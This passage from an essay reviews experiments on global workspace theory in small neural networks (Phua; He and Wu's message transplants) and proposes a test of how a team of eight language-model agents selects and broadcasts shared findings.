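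The drop at two slots is a little surprising, since two cues should fit into two slots. Phua compares it to people trying to hold more than they have room for. But the agents were trained with four slots, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar workspace size.

The experiment shows that the agents depended on the workspace and that its size mattered, but it doesn't test competition, as Phua points out. New information went into the first empty slot, and when all the slots were full, it always overwrote the same one. Space was limited, but information wasn't selected by its content, just as it isn't on a board that evicts findings by a fixed rule.

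Phua also found that broadcasting spreads errors. Adding random noise to the slots, at about 4% of the signal's strength, reduced accuracy on the reports from 100% to 75%. A team that shares a few findings with everyone could be similarly fragile, which is a reason to test it with false findings as well as true ones.

### Swapping one message

Even if content enters the shared memory and is sent to every module, the modules may not use it. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu test this by transplanting a message from one run of a network into another.

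The main network is a small language model with four modules. One module reads records of who holds each object, another reads records of where each person is, and the other two have no records. In each round, the modules send messages to a workspace. A learned rule weights each message, and every module receives the weighted mixture. To answer "Where is the football?", the network has to combine facts from both sets of records.

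Suppose that in the first run Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second run, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu take the message about who has the football from the second run and put it into the first. The answer then depends on what the location module does:

| What the location module does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the new message | Room |
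| Passes on the answer from the second run | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own records | Hospital |

The third outcome matches global workspace theory, because the module combines the broadcast with its own knowledge. In four trained models, this outcome occurred in 97.2% of 2,048 cases with the transplant and 0.4% without it. He and Wu first checked the method on small networks built either to pass answers on or to combine facts, and it identified the type of network correctly in all 4,096 cases.

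He and Wu also trained a workspace network in which a single module could read all the records. This network had several modules, competition for a shared workspace and a broadcast to every module, so it would do well on a checklist of such features. Two copies of it answered every test question correctly. None of the 2,048 answers He and Wu checked changed when they set the broadcast to zero or replaced it with one from another run. One module could work out the answer alone, so the network had learned not to rely on the broadcast.

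Tests that switch a channel off can also underestimate how much a network uses it. He and Wu gave two models a second route between the modules. Zeroing the workspace then reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512, but transplanting a message still changed 76 and 134 answers to the answer that combined both sets of facts. Agents in a team often have a second route too, since one agent may discover for itself what another has posted.

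### Broadcast without a contest

He and Wu also trained networks without the competition, giving each of the four messages and an empty option a fixed weight of one fifth. These networks answered 2,001 of 2,048 questions correctly, compared with 2,006 for networks with learned weights. Transplanting a single message had a smaller effect in the fixed-weight networks, where 1,835 answers followed it, compared with 1,990 with learned weights, because one message made up only a fifth of the mixture. When He and Wu transplanted the messages from all three rounds that mattered, 2,001 answers followed them in both kinds of network.

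So modules can make good use of a broadcast without a contest to enter it. This supports the view that competition and use are separate conditions, and suggests that a team on an open board could use its shared findings well. But it is weak evidence against the need for a contest. Only two of the four modules had facts to send, and their messages could all go into the mixture together, so leaving any out would have helped little. A network of 80 modules that all had relevant facts to send might do much worse with equal weights.

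The learned version also involved little competition. He and Wu measured the weights in four models with less training. At the step that mattered most, the module with the missing fact received between 96% and 99.5% of the weight on average, and it had the largest weight in every case. The weights hardly changed when the facts did, so the type of question seems to have decided which module won, regardless of the module's content. A theorist who thinks that consciousness requires competition could fairly say that neither version contained much of it. He and Wu leave capacity limits and ignition to future tests.

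### A test for the eight agents

These experiments suggest a test for the shop's team. It plants the report of the slow clock among other findings and measures how often it gets in:

1. Prepare a pool of findings, all 500 tokens long, and have a judge who doesn't know the purpose of the test rank them by strength.
2. Write two versions of the report. The average version says that a server's clock is ninety seconds slow, and it outranks half the pool. The strong version adds that every double charge passed through that server, and it outranks nine findings in ten.
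3. In each run, offer one version alongside 1, 7, 15 or 31 rivals from the pool. With one finding per agent there are seven rivals. With two or four per agent there are 15 or 31.
4. Shuffle the order of the findings and which agent submits each one. If the winner depends on the agent's name or position, the contest is between agents, as it nearly was in He and Wu's network.
5. Record which agents have the report in their context windows in the next round, and check again several rounds later.
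6. Repeat everything with a selector that has the same number of places but fills them at random.

The rules of each mechanism imply a curve. If n rivals compete for k places, and each rival has a chance p of outranking the report, the report gets in when fewer than k rivals outrank it. With two places, the chance of this is

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Each rival has a probability p of 0.1 of outranking the strong version. With seven rivals, the chance that none outranks it is 48% and the chance that exactly one does is 37%, so it gets in 85% of the time.

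The figures below are predictions derived from the rules in this way, not measurements. They assume a memory that starts empty, a lock that lets agents write in random order for 30 seconds each, and a selector that ranks findings exactly as the judge did.

| Mechanism | Version of the report | 1 rival | 7 rivals | 15 rivals | 31 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open board | Either | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
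| Lock, after four minutes | Either | 100% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Lock, once everyone has written | Either | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Evict the lowest score, ten places | Strong | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Evict the lowest score, ten places | Average | 100% | 100% | 85% | 1% |
| Arbiter, two places | Strong | 100% | 85% | 55% | 17% |
| Arbiter, two places | Average | 100% | 6% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
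| Random choice, two places | Either | 100% | 25% | 13% | 6% |

The open board's line is flat because no finding can keep another out. The lock gives the same flat line in the end, but a measurement after four minutes would show entry falling as rivals increased, as it would under a random choice with eight places, so the test needs a second measurement.

Under the eviction rule, the average version's chances don't change until there are more than ten findings, and then they fall quickly. If the memory had twenty places, the fall would start after 19 rivals. Changing the limit and checking that the fall moves with it would confirm that the limit is what excludes findings.

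The random selector is the most important control because it has scarcity and rivalry but doesn't select by content. Varying only the number of rivals can't distinguish a random selector from an arbiter. If the planted finding's strength varied from run to run like that of its rivals, both would admit it 25% of the time with seven rivals. They differ in how much more often they admit a strong version of the finding than an average one. With seven rivals, this gap is 79 percentage points for a perfect arbiter and zero for the random selector. A language model acting as the arbiter would rank findings noisily, so its gap would probably fall in between.

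He and Wu's equal weights are a different control from a random selector, because they admit every message at reduced strength, much as a summariser does, while a random selector still leaves findings out. If a team finds the cause of the double charges as often with random choice as with its arbiter, the arbiter's judgement adds nothing, even if the team's findings do compete.

### The remaining conditions

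To test whether selection depends on what the team already shares, an experimenter can offer the same findings with and without the list of payments with impossible times in the shared memory. If it does, the report of the slow clock should get in more often when the list is there. Changing the team's goal while keeping the findings fixed tests whether selection depends on the goal.

To test displacement, an experimenter plants the report first and offers stronger findings in later rounds. The eviction rule should eventually remove the report, but the report should stay if an arbiter adds its winners to a board with no size limit.

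Counting the agents that receive the report in each run can show whether they share a common outcome. Suppose each of eight agents searches the board separately and has a 10% chance of finding the report. An average of 0.8 agents find it per run, with none in 43% of runs, one in 38% and more than one in the rest. If a single selection serves the whole team and the report has a 10% chance of winning, the average is also 0.8, but all eight agents receive it in 10% of runs and none do in the other 90%. As in Dehaene and Naccache's threshold test, the two cases differ in the spread across runs but not in the average.

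Counting how many agents act on the report takes more care, because an agent might check the clocks for its own reasons. A control run without the report shows how often this happens. The transplant test suggests a more precise method, which is to change the server named in the report. Suppose the report names server 3, and the agent for the payment logs responds by listing the payments that server 3 handled. The experimenter reruns the round with "server 6" in the report and everything else the same. An agent that ignores the report will do what it did before, and one that only passes it on will repeat that server 6's clock is slow. An agent that uses the report will list the payments that server 6 handled, which it can only get from its own logs.

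The entry tests take little compute because the findings are already written and only the selector has to run. A hundred runs for each combination of rivals and strength gives a standard error of about four percentage points when the true rate is 25%. Each mechanism therefore needs 800 runs, or 1,600 with the random control. Runs in which all eight agents keep working take far more compute, so it makes sense to do fewer of them and compare only the clearest cases.

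It is uncertain whether anyone has published a test like this on a team of language-model agents. In January 2026, *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* still listed agreed tests of bottlenecks and of suppression under overload among the field's most pressing needs. Phua's agents and He and Wu's modules are parts of small trained networks, and Shang's Global Workspace Agents were published without experiments. The nearest result may be He and Wu's experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary language model. The model wrote down a name and, in a later turn, looked it up in a table of codes. After He and Wu transplanted the internal representation of a different name, 71 of 128 answers combined the new name with the existing table, up from 12. Agents on a shared board also write text that is read in a later turn, so the same method should work there, and more simply,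 because the experimenter can change the text itself.
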